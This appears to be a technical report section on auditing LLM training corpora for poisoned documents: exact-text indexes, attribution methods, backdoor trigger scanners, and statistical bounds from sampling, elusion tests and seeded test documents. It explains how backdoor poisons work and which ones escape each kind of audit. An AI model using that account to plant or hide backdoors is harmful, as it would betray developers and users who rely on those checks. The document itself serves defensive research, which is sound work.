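The software searches for a phrase backwards. To find "ana" in "banana", it starts with the final "a", which begins three of the word's endings, "a", "ana" and "anana". The letters before those endings are n, n and b, so "na" occurs twice. Both endings that begin with "na" have an "a" before them, so "ana" also occurs twice. The number of steps depends on the length of the phrase, not the size of the corpus. The software stores the preceding letters in a column, which compresses well because identical letters tend to bunch together. It can also rebuild the original text from this column.

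Xu and colleagues indexed 46 terabytes of web text in 50 days on one machine, and the index was 44% the size of the text. Counting how often a string appeared in each corpus took less than half a second for strings of up to ten characters and up to 25 seconds for strings of 1,000 characters. The Olmo 3 mix is around 24 terabytes, at about four bytes per token, so one machine could index it in about four weeks at the same speed.

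The search matches text exactly, but an auditor can still find slightly altered copies by looking up many short pieces of a document. Xu and colleagues used this method to check whether questions from 24 standard tests of language models had leaked into web corpora. They cut each question into overlapping 50-character strings and counted it as copied if at least 80% of the strings occurred in the corpus. For one reading test, up to 40% of the entries counted as copied.

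Exact search fails when text has been rewritten more heavily. *OLMoTrace* matches a model's output to training documents by their longest shared strings, and *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on programs with renamed variables. Renaming broke the shared strings into short fragments that many documents contain, and the true source no longer ranked first for longer snippets. A fixed trigger phrase is harder for an attacker to disguise, because the same phrase has to appear many times in the training data for the model to learn it.

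### From one poison to the rest

Finding one poisoned document can help an auditor remove many more if it leads to the others. Suppose 250 of 260 million documents are poisoned. An auditor who reads 720,000 at random has an even chance of finding at least one, and would find 0.7 on average. If any poison led to all the others, the auditor would remove 125 on average. Tracing wouldn't need to be complete, since finding 60% of the 250 would leave 100, too few for the gibberish backdoor.

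Once an auditor has one poisoned page, the most direct way to trace others is to search for strings they share. A 500-word page contains 496 five-word strings, and looking them all up in an index would take about eight minutes at a second per query. Most would probably occur only once or be everyday expressions. A strange phrase found in a few hundred documents would stand out, and the index could retrieve all of them. Starting from one poisoned page limits the candidates to a few hundred strings, whereas counting repeated strings across the whole corpus produces millions of harmless ones.

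Poisoned examples may also share a source. In the Slovak corpus, Šuppa and colleagues found a machine-generated farm spread over 2,851 hosts, with an average of 494 documents each. The hosts were linked by their nearly identical addresses, all on subdomains of the same free hosting service. An auditor who removed only the host of the first bad page would have missed almost all the rest.

A third way is to search for examples whose embeddings are similar to those of known ones. Thiel's team at Stanford used the embeddings in the LAION data to find the pictures most similar to confirmed ones, which gave them hundreds of thousands of new candidates to check. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection checked the first matches, because a false match would have led the search to unrelated pictures. In text, this approach suits poisons on the same subject but would work poorly if they shared only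 a short phrase.

Auditors can test whether a suspicious group of documents plants a backdoor by fine-tuning a small model on it, but training on the group alone can miss a real backdoor. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a model trained only on a small set of poisoned examples might not learn the backdoor, although the same examples worked reliably when mixed with clean ones of the same task and format. In a simplified model, the clean examples made it possible to tell which feature of the poisoned ones was the trigger. The test should therefore include ordinary data as well.

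### Counting first and reading later

An auditor without a phrase or known item to search for can look for oddities in the corpus's metadata, which takes much less work than reading the documents. Šuppa and colleagues tested this on the Slovak portion of FineWeb2, using a language model with eleven read-only tools as the auditor. The model could count and group all 26.5 million documents without limit, by fields such as website, crawl date, duplicate-cluster size, number of swear words and the language filter's confidence, but it could read at most 300 documents. Its instructions asked for systematic faults but didn't name any.

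For each fault, the agent wrote a rule that selects the affected documents, and a native speaker labelled samples without knowing which rule had selected them. Three runs produced seven distinct rules, which covered free-hosting spam, adult spam, Czech text labelled as Slovak and a supposed network of machine-translated pages. The labels supported six of the rules, with 53% to 100% of the labelled documents faulty, compared with 8% in a random control group. For the seventh rule, which targeted the supposed translation network, only 7% were faulty. Each run cost between $2.21 and $2.84 and used fewer than 200 reads. Running all the rules on the whole corpus takes 0.7 seconds because they use only metadata.

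The researchers also gave the same language model 300 documents chosen by simpler methods. One method was random sampling, and each of the others picked the documents that were most extreme on a single signal. The model saw each document's metadata and first 400 characters.

| How the documents were chosen | Documents read | Rules confirmed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 300 | 2 | $1.22 |
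| Lowest confidence that the text is Slovak | 300 | 4 | $1.03 |
| Language detectors disagree | 300 | 2 | $1.16 |
| Largest duplicate clusters | 300 | 2 | $1.06 |
| By the agent, run 1 | 197 | 2 | $2.21 |
| By the agent, run 2 | 180 | 3 | $2.84 |
| By the agent, run 3 | 173 | 3 | $2.45 |

The best simple method beat every agent run at less than half the cost, though the comparison is uneven because the agent had tools the other methods lacked. Šuppa and colleagues say that one simple signal would have led to each fault the agent confirmed, and that the agent's contribution was to measure and explain the faults and leave reusable tests.

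The low-confidence sample revealed a group of 1,717 adult pages made up of tags, about one document in 15,000. A random sample of 300 would have had a 2% chance of including one of them, and a 95% chance would have required 46,000 documents. A good clue can therefore reveal groups that a modest random sample would probably miss. But a set of 250 poisons would be about a seventh the size of this group, and the clue worked because the pages were odd in a way that showed up in a metadata field. Fluent Slovak poisons would presumably get ordinary confidence scores. Putting all 250 on one website would not make them stand out in a table of documents per site either, since the average site in this corpus has 75 documents.

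The labels measure how often a rule's selections are faulty, but they don't measure how many faulty documents it misses. The agent's smallest finding covered 0.12% of the corpus, or about 32,000 documents, so the experiment gives no evidence that such an agent could find a group of only a few hundred.

### Tracing a behaviour back to documents

If a model does something strange, an auditor can ask which training documents taught it to. Methods for answering this are called data attribution. The best-known kind, influence functions, estimates how much the behaviour would change if one document had counted for slightly more in training. It uses gradients, lists of numbers that show how each of the model's parameters would have to move to make a given text more likely. If g_d is the gradient for a training document and g_q is the gradient for the strange answer, the document's influence is approximately

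g_q · H⁻¹ g_d.

H describes how sharply the model's error changes as its parameters change, and H⁻¹ corrects for the error being more sensitive to some parameter changes than others. A large positive score means training on the document made the model more likely to give the answer.

Influence functions use a separate gradient for every document, with one number for each model parameter. For a model with 7 billion parameters and the 3.87 billion documents in the Olmo 3 mix, storing the gradients at two bytes per number would take 54 exabytes, about two million times the size of the text. Liu and colleagues call influence functions intractable for training data of trillions of tokens.

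Newer methods compress the gradients. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) applied one to models with up to 32 billion parameters, but traced their behaviour only to post-training data. *STRIDE* (2026) tested attribution on up to 18.2 billion tokens of pretraining data, with a model of 1.38 billion parameters. Two rival methods were too slow to finish at that scale, even though 18.2 billion tokens is about 0.3% of the Olmo 3 mix. The predictions of two older methods correlated only weakly, at 0.07 to 0.15, with the measured effects of training on different subsets.

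Attribution works much better on fine-tuning data. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tests a method that uses gradients with respect to the model's internal representations of the text. In a set of 5,000 examples, 5% of them poisoned, the method started from a prompt that triggers the backdoor and found the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision. Methods based on parameter gradients did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar.

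*Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) traces a programming assistant's bad suggestion back to the poisoned training examples behind it. Its tool missed fewer than 3% of the poisons, and removing the flagged examples cut the attacks' success rates to 3% or less. In one case, the tool wrongly flagged 40 of 80,000 clean examples. Those are excellent results for a fine-tuning set, but the same false-positive rate on 260 million documents would produce 130,000 false flags.

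These methods all need the right example of the bad behaviour. In an experiment on an 8-billion-parameter model, *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) compared queries with and without the trigger and with and without the harmful answer. Only the query with both the trigger and the harmful answer matched what the poisons had taught. The attack's success rate was 5% after the researchers removed the harmful poisons and retrained the model, but about 81% when they removed harmless examples instead. An auditor who sees the harmful answer but doesn't know what prompted it may therefore trace the wrong documents.

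*OLMoTrace* compares text, so it doesn't need to compute gradients. For each answer, it finds the longest strings that also occur in the training data, keeps the rarest, and shows up to ten source documents for each. Tracing an average answer takes about 4.5 seconds. This could work well for an attacker's fixed command, which would appear word for word in the poisons. But Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that a document caused the answer. And if the poisons teach a behaviour without stating it, there is no string to match.

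### Looking for the trigger in the model

Developers who have no example of the bad behaviour can try to extract the trigger from the model. The model was trained on the whole corpus, not just a random sample of it, and may have memorised some of the poisoned documents.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner, *Trigger in the Haystack*, that searches a trained model for backdoor triggers. The scanner makes the model generate text freely, looks for recurring strings, and ranks them by how much they change the model's output and internal attention. It detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though with so few clean models the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. It also recovered a working trigger from most, but not all, of six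 models backdoored to write insecure code, which varies more than a fixed output. If the scanner recovers the right phrase, a full-text search of the training data can find every poisoned example that contains it.

The scanner works only if poisoned text appears when the model generates freely. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose backdoor responded to people obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 short texts the model generated was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. *ToxScreen* (2026) notes that the scanner also assumes the trigger is a single fixed phrase at the start of each prompt, so it doesn't cover triggers whose wording or position varies.

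Another approach reconstructs the attacker's intended output. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) describes BAIT, a tool that appends each token in the model's vocabulary, one at a time, to ordinary prompts and observes how the model continues. If a token begins the planted output, a backdoored model tends to finish that output whatever the prompt was. An auditor could then search the corpus for the output. Trigger reconstruction cannot find poisons that work without a trigger.

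Phantom Transfer, whose poisons passed every data filter that Draganov and colleagues tried, is a harder test for audits of the model. They asked the models directly about their favourite things and also used Petri, a system in which one language model questions the suspect model over several turns and another judges the conversation. With openly available models, they could write the beginning of an answer, such as "My loyalty is to", and let the model finish it. These audits sometimes revealed that an attack had occurred, but they did worse on models whose preference appeared only with a trigger.

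An audit of the model can detect poisoning that data filters miss, but finding that a model has an unexplained preference for Ronald Reagan doesn't identify the documents responsible. The developer could discard a dataset that was entirely poisoned. If only a minority of the documents were poisoned, the developer would need attribution methods to trace the preference to them, because the features they share are too faint for a text search to find.

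### When there is no clue

The table lists what an auditor needs before following each kind of clue, and what kind of poison would leave no such clue.

| Clue | What the auditor needs beforehand | Poison that would escape |
|---|---|---|
| Known bad item | A list of hashes or texts from earlier cases | Anything newly written |
| Suspicious phrase | The phrase and an index of the corpus | Poisons with no wording in common |
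| Odd metadata | Detailed records for every document | Documents with ordinary records |
| One confirmed poison | A first find that a reader recognised | Poisons with no detectable link between them |
| Strange behaviour | An example of it and access to the training data | A backdoor nobody has set off |
| Reconstructed trigger | Access to the trained model | A trigger that varies or never surfaces |

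A few hundred new poisoned documents with ordinary records and an unknown trigger could leave none of these clues. The auditor wouldn't know to search for the phrase they share, and would have only random sampling and general-purpose filters.

Defenders have the advantage of acting after the attacker. An attacker has to fix the text of the poisons before training begins, without knowing which detectors will exist a year later, while the developer can search the same corpus again whenever a clue appears. The attacker may supply that clue, because using the backdoor requires putting the trigger in a prompt. A developer who logs prompts and notices the resulting behaviour has the phrase to search for and the example needed for attribution. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity detected an active backdoor with an AUC above 99% in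 controlled tests, though an attacker could train a backdoor to evade a known classifier.

Searching a dataset again can work. In 2024, LAION used hashes it had kept to remove links that its original filters had missed. Stanford had only links to work with, and about 30% of the addresses it checked were dead, so nobody could tell what had been there. A developer who wants to be able to search later has to keep the exact text of the training mix, with its sources and dates. For the Olmo 3 mix, the text and an index would take about 35 terabytes, which costs very little to store compared with training.

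The reply is weaker if the backdoor has to work only once. It also fails if the model runs on someone else's computer, because the developer can't see the prompts. Removing the documents doesn't repair a model already trained on them. Thiel told Hendrix that most of the harm from LAION-5B lay in the models, and that probably thousands of them derived from Stable Diffusion 1.5. He didn't know of any action by the platforms that hosted them.

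## Can an audit show that a corpus is clean?

A random sample with no detected poisons can still provide evidence of an upper limit on the number in the corpus. If the corpus contains K poisons, a perfect reader has a chance of about exp(−nK/N) of missing them all, where n is the sample size and N is the corpus size. By the rule of three, this chance falls to 5% when K is about 3N/n. If a perfect reader finds no poisons, that is therefore good evidence that the corpus contains fewer than about 3N/n.

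The 95% confidence means that if the corpus contained K or more poisoned examples, at most one random sample in twenty would turn up none of them. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the corpus is clean, because that probability also depends on how likely an attack was before the audit.

### What a clean sample rules out

The table assumes a corpus of 260 million documents and a reader who never misses a poison and spends a minute on each document.

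| Documents read, none poisoned | Number of poisons ruled out, with 95% confidence | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 780,000 or more | 17 hours |
| 100,000 | 7,800 or more | 1,700 hours |
| 1 million | 780 or more | 17,000 hours |
| 3.1 million | 250 or more | 52,000 hours |
| 7.7 million | 100 or more | 128,000 hours |
| 247 million | 1 or more | 4.1 million hours |

Showing that the corpus contains fewer than 100 poisoned documents would take 64 people a year and cost about $3.8 million. That threshold is useful because the gibberish backdoor tested by Souly and colleagues failed with 100 poisoned documents. Showing that the corpus contains none requires checking 95% of it.

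Election auditors accept the same compromise. Aslam and colleagues point out that only a full recount could show that no fraud occurred, so they try to rule out fraud large enough to change the result. Their test starts by assuming that the reported result is wrong, and a clean sample lets the auditor reject that assumption. A single bad precinct doesn't prove that the wrong candidate won, but it does lead to a wider investigation.

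Real readers miss some poisons, so the required sample grows in inverse proportion to the share they catch. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) cites an experiment in which people reviewing documents for a lawsuit caught 59% of the relevant ones on average, with a range from 25% to 80%. If readers caught 59% of poisons, the required sample would grow from 7.7 million documents to 13 million, and if they caught 10%, it would grow to 77 million. If they caught less than about 3%, even reading the whole corpus would not rule out 100 poisons.

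### Sampling what a filter passed

Most developers will filter a corpus before anyone reads it, so the auditor needs to know how much the filter missed. Lawyers face the same problem when a court orders a company to hand over relevant documents. The company uses search terms or a classifier to find documents likely to be relevant, and its reviewers read only those. People are poor at judging how much such searches miss. Grossman and Cormack recount a 1985 study in which lawyers and paralegals searched until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but on average they had found only 20%.

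The elusion test checks for relevant documents that a search missed. It draws a random sample from the documents the search did not select. The share of relevant documents in the sample, called the elusion rate, estimates the share among all the unselected documents. *An Elusive Dialogue on Legal Search* (e-Discovery Team, 2012) describes a strict version, in which the search passes only if the sample contains no relevant documents. For a training corpus, the auditor would sample the documents that the filter let through.

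A patent case shows how little such a test can reveal about rare documents. In *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC* (2023), Favro, a court-appointed official, ruled on a dispute over emails. One company had read a random sample of 2,397 of the 590,706 documents it had not selected and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. The other company later proposed one more search phrase, which returned 28 documents, all relevant and none in the sample. By the time Favro ruled, the unselected pile had grown to 662,502 documents, and he estimated from the elusion rate that about 530 of them were relevant.

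Favro doubted the sample because it had missed the 28 documents, and ordered the company to review the results of a further search. The order was sensible, but missing the documents was not evidence of a faulty sample. The company had read one document in 246, so it had an 89% chance of missing all 28. The search phrase found them because somebody had a clue about what to look for.

Favro mentions 2% as an example of an elusion rate that two parties might agree to accept, but warns that a low rate can mislead when relevant documents are rare. In a corpus of 260 million documents, 2% would be 5.2 million.

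Grossman and Cormack suggest reading 1,600 of the documents that a classifier left out. They calculate that if none is relevant, at most 0.23% of all the unselected documents are, which would be about 600,000 in the larger corpus. They say that sampling can't usefully estimate very small percentages, and give the example of asking 2,400 Canadians whether they received a cancer diagnosis that day. Probably nobody would say yes, and the result would show only that there were fewer than 57,000 diagnoses nationwide, when the real number is about 617.

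A clean sample can also make a filter look perfect: if a sample of the documents it passed contains no poisons, the obvious estimate of its recall is 100%. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns that small samples give this false impression. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that sampling only the passed documents (an elusion sample) can overestimate recall, and recommends sampling the flagged documents too.

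### A guarantee and its price

In *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) turn the elusion test into a guarantee that holds for samples of any size. Their audit applies to any filter that selects some items from a collection for closer inspection. The items the filter leaves out form the excluded pool, and the audit puts an upper limit on the number of relevant items in that pool. For a poison filter, the selected items are the flagged documents, and the excluded pool is everything that goes on to training.

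Their first result is that reading flagged documents, however many, can't provide such a limit. Two corpora could have identical flagged documents even if the excluded pool contains no poison in one corpus and only poison in the other. An auditor who reads only flagged documents can't tell the two corpora apart.

The auditor must therefore draw n documents at random from the excluded pool and count the poisoned ones. The 95% upper confidence limit is the largest number of poisoned documents the pool could contain and still give a count this low or lower at least 5% of the time. The calculation is exact for a pool of known size and assumes nothing about what poisoned documents look like.

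| Share of the excluded pool to rule out | Clean reads, one filter | Clean reads per filter, ten filters | That share of 260 million documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 51 | 26 million |
| 5% | 59 | 104 | 13 million |
| 2% | 149 | 263 | 5.2 million |
| 1% | 299 | 528 | 2.6 million |
| 0.5% | 598 | 1,058 | 1.3 million |

The numbers in the ten-filter column are higher because each extra test adds a chance of error. All the samples are small enough to read in a few days, but the last column shows what the guarantee would mean for a web corpus. A hundred poisoned documents are 0.00004% of 260 million, and ruling them out still takes reading 7.7 million documents and finding none poisoned.

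In Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's worked example, a filter selects 30,000 of 100,000 sentences. The auditor reads 300 of the other 70,000, finds nothing relevant, and can conclude with 97.5% confidence that the filter missed at most 853 relevant sentences. One relevant sentence in the sample would raise that limit to 1,287, and two would raise it to 1,668. The auditor also reads 500 of the selected sentences and finds 100 relevant, which gives a lower limit of 4,983 relevant sentences among the 30,000. Combining the two limits gives 95% confidence that the filter's recall is at least 85%.

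The recall figure is strong because relevant sentences are common. Suppose instead that a filter had caught 250 confirmed poisons in a web corpus. If an auditor then sampled 300 of the remaining 260 million documents and found no poisons, up to 3.2 million could still be there, so the audit would establish only that the filter's recall was at least 0.008%.

Choosing documents more cleverly cannot avoid most of this reading. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove a minimum for any audit that works wherever the poisons are, even if the auditor chooses each document based on earlier findings and reads every flagged document without counting it toward the total. Suppose the audit must have a 95% chance of clearing a clean corpus and at most a 5% chance of clearing one where the filter missed 100 poisons. The auditor must then read at least 2.3 million of the 260 million documents on average. The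 proof places the 100 poisons at random. Until the auditor reaches one, the audit proceeds exactly as it would on a clean corpus, so the auditor will stop and approve the corpus at the same point unless they find a poison first.

Targeted audits get below this minimum by relying on assumptions about the poisons, such as where they come from or how they are worded, so a clean result is only as reliable as those assumptions.

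The guarantee also holds only if the filter is final before the auditor reads the sample. If a poisoned example turns up and the developer improves the filter in response, the auditor can't use the same sample to certify the new version, because that sample influenced its design. The auditor needs a fresh sample, which is a minor burden at 299 reads but a серious one at 7.7 million.

To account for reviewers' mistakes, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari divide the limit by the lowest sensitivity a reviewer could have. That sensitivity has to be measured, but naturally occurring poisoned examples are too rare to measure it on.

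### Planting test documents

Seeding works around the shortage. The auditor writes harmless documents containing a feature the pipeline should catch, such as a made-up phrase, and mixes these seeds into the raw data, keeping a private list of them. The developer then runs the whole pipeline as usual, from text extraction to human readers. The auditor counts how many seeds each stage caught and deletes the rest before training starts.

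If a filter's recall were 99%, it would catch all 299 seeds with probability 0.99^299, or just under 5%. With lower recall, a perfect score would be even less likely. A perfect score therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that recall on documents like the seeds is at least 99%. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) reports a smaller case of the same arithmetic, in which samples of 14 or more are enough to certify 80% recall.

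| Seeds caught | Measured recall | Recall is at least (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 59 of 59 | 100% | 95% |
| 299 of 299 | 100% | 99% |
| 298 of 299 | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| 270 of 300 | 90% | 86.7% |
| 2,995 of 2,995 | 100% | 99.9% |

These figures would apply to real poisons only if the seeds were a random sample of them, and nobody can sample future attacks. The language-model judge in the Phantom Transfer experiments would probably have passed a test with 299 seeds that contained an invented trigger word, but it missed nearly all the Phantom Transfer poisons when it had no description of the attack.

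An auditor can broaden the test by adding variants of each seed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give a certificate that covers variants such as paraphrases, spelling changes and scanning errors. If a filter catches one random variant of each of 300 relevant items, then with 97.5% confidence it misses at most 1.2% of all such variants on average. They stress that the certificate covers only the kinds of variant the auditor declared beforehand.

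Seeds can also test human readers, provided the readers can't tell which documents are seeds. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) warns that if reviewers know or can guess how somebody labelled a document earlier, there is no limit on the error in the estimate. Grossman and Cormack would shuffle samples of selected and unselected documents and give them to an independent reader who doesn't know which is which. Seeds written from one template would fail this condition, because a reader would recognise the template after the first few.

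### Three checks on one corpus

In this example, a developer with 260 million documents excludes the 3.4% that are pages with comments, which leaves 251 million. The developer then filters these and checks a random sample of what remains. The filter caught 270 of 300 seeds and flags 0.1% of harmless documents. An attacker has planted 1,000 poisons, 600 of them in comments. In the first column of figures, the filter catches 90% of the other 400, as it did with the seeds. In the second, it catches only 30%.

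| Stage | Filter catches 90% | Filter catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Poisons planted | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Left after excluding pages with comments | 400 | 400 |
| Left after the filter | 40 | 280 |
| Chance that 100,000 random documents include one | 1.6% | 11% |

The gibberish backdoor would presumably fail in the first case and probably work in the second. The random check is unlikely to show the developer which case applies.

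Multiplying the layers' failure rates (40% × 10% = 4%) assumes that they fail independently. But a poison that avoids comment pages may come from a more careful attacker, who owns a whole website and writes longer, more natural text. The filter would then do worse on the poisons that reach it. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give a version of the calculation that does not assume independence, in which the share that escapes every layer is the product of the layers' miss rates, each measured *on what the earlier layers missed*.

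The auditor should therefore measure the filter on seeds that survive the source rule, which requires more seeds. If 300 seeds went in and the source rule removed 180, only 120 would reach the filter, and catching all of them would certify a recall of 97.5% instead of 99%.

The random check has a similar weakness. Poisons that the filtering software missed may also look normal to a person, so a reader who caught 90% of the seeds might catch almost none of these poisons.

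If a perfect reader finds no poison in 100,000 documents sampled from those that remain, the auditor can conclude that fewer than about 7,500 poisons are left, whatever the other layers did. To support a lower limit, the auditor has to rely on the filter. If the filter catches at least 86.7% of poisons and missed 100, it would have caught at least 650 or so. Reading about 1,150 of the roughly 251,000 flagged documents at random would then find at least one poison 95% of the time. Finding none in those 19 hours of reading would therefore support the claim that fewer than 100 poisons remain. The seed test and the reading each have a 5% chance of misleading the auditor, so the overall confidence is at least 90%.

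The reduction from 7.7 million reads to 1,150 depends entirely on the assumption that the filter catches real poisons as often as it catches seeds. If it caught only 1% of real poisons and 100 remained in the corpus, about one would be in the flagged pile, and the 1,150 reads would have a 0.5% chance of finding it.

### What an audit report should state

A reader can't interpret "we found no poisoned documents" without the numbers behind it. The examples in the table are for the random check above, with 50 seeds hidden among the documents the readers saw.

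| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Population | 251 million documents, after exclusions and filtering |
| Sampling frame, the list from which the auditor drew | Every document in that population, each with an equal chance |
| Sample size | 100,000 documents, one reader each |
| Measured sensitivity | Readers caught 45 of 50 hidden seeds, so at least 80% for that kind of document |
| Result | No poisons found |
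| Smallest number of poisons that the audit had a 95% chance of detecting | About 9,400 |

The last line follows from the others, and it is the one a developer would be most tempted to leave out. The report should also describe the seeds, explain how readers handled suspicious documents, and confirm that nobody changed the filter after reading the sample.

The court in the Deal Genius case required much the same. The company had to disclose how many documents its search had left unselected, how many of those it had sampled and how many relevant ones it had found. Favro could then work out the elusion rate himself. He also noticed that the company had given the number of unselected documents as 590,800, then 590,706, then 662,502, without explaining the changes. The last change raises the estimate of missed documents by 12%.

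Recent corpus documentation supplies some of these items. Ettinger and colleagues publish document counts for each stage of the Olmo 3 pipeline, which give the population size. Oepen and colleagues report how many documents people inspected in each language and give ranges that allow for sampling error. Those inspections measured quality, though, and they averaged 348 documents per language. Finding no poison in a sample of that size from 18 billion English pages would not rule out 155 million poisoned pages. The NSA's guidance suggests asking data providers to certify that they know of no compromised material, but that certificate requires none of these figures.
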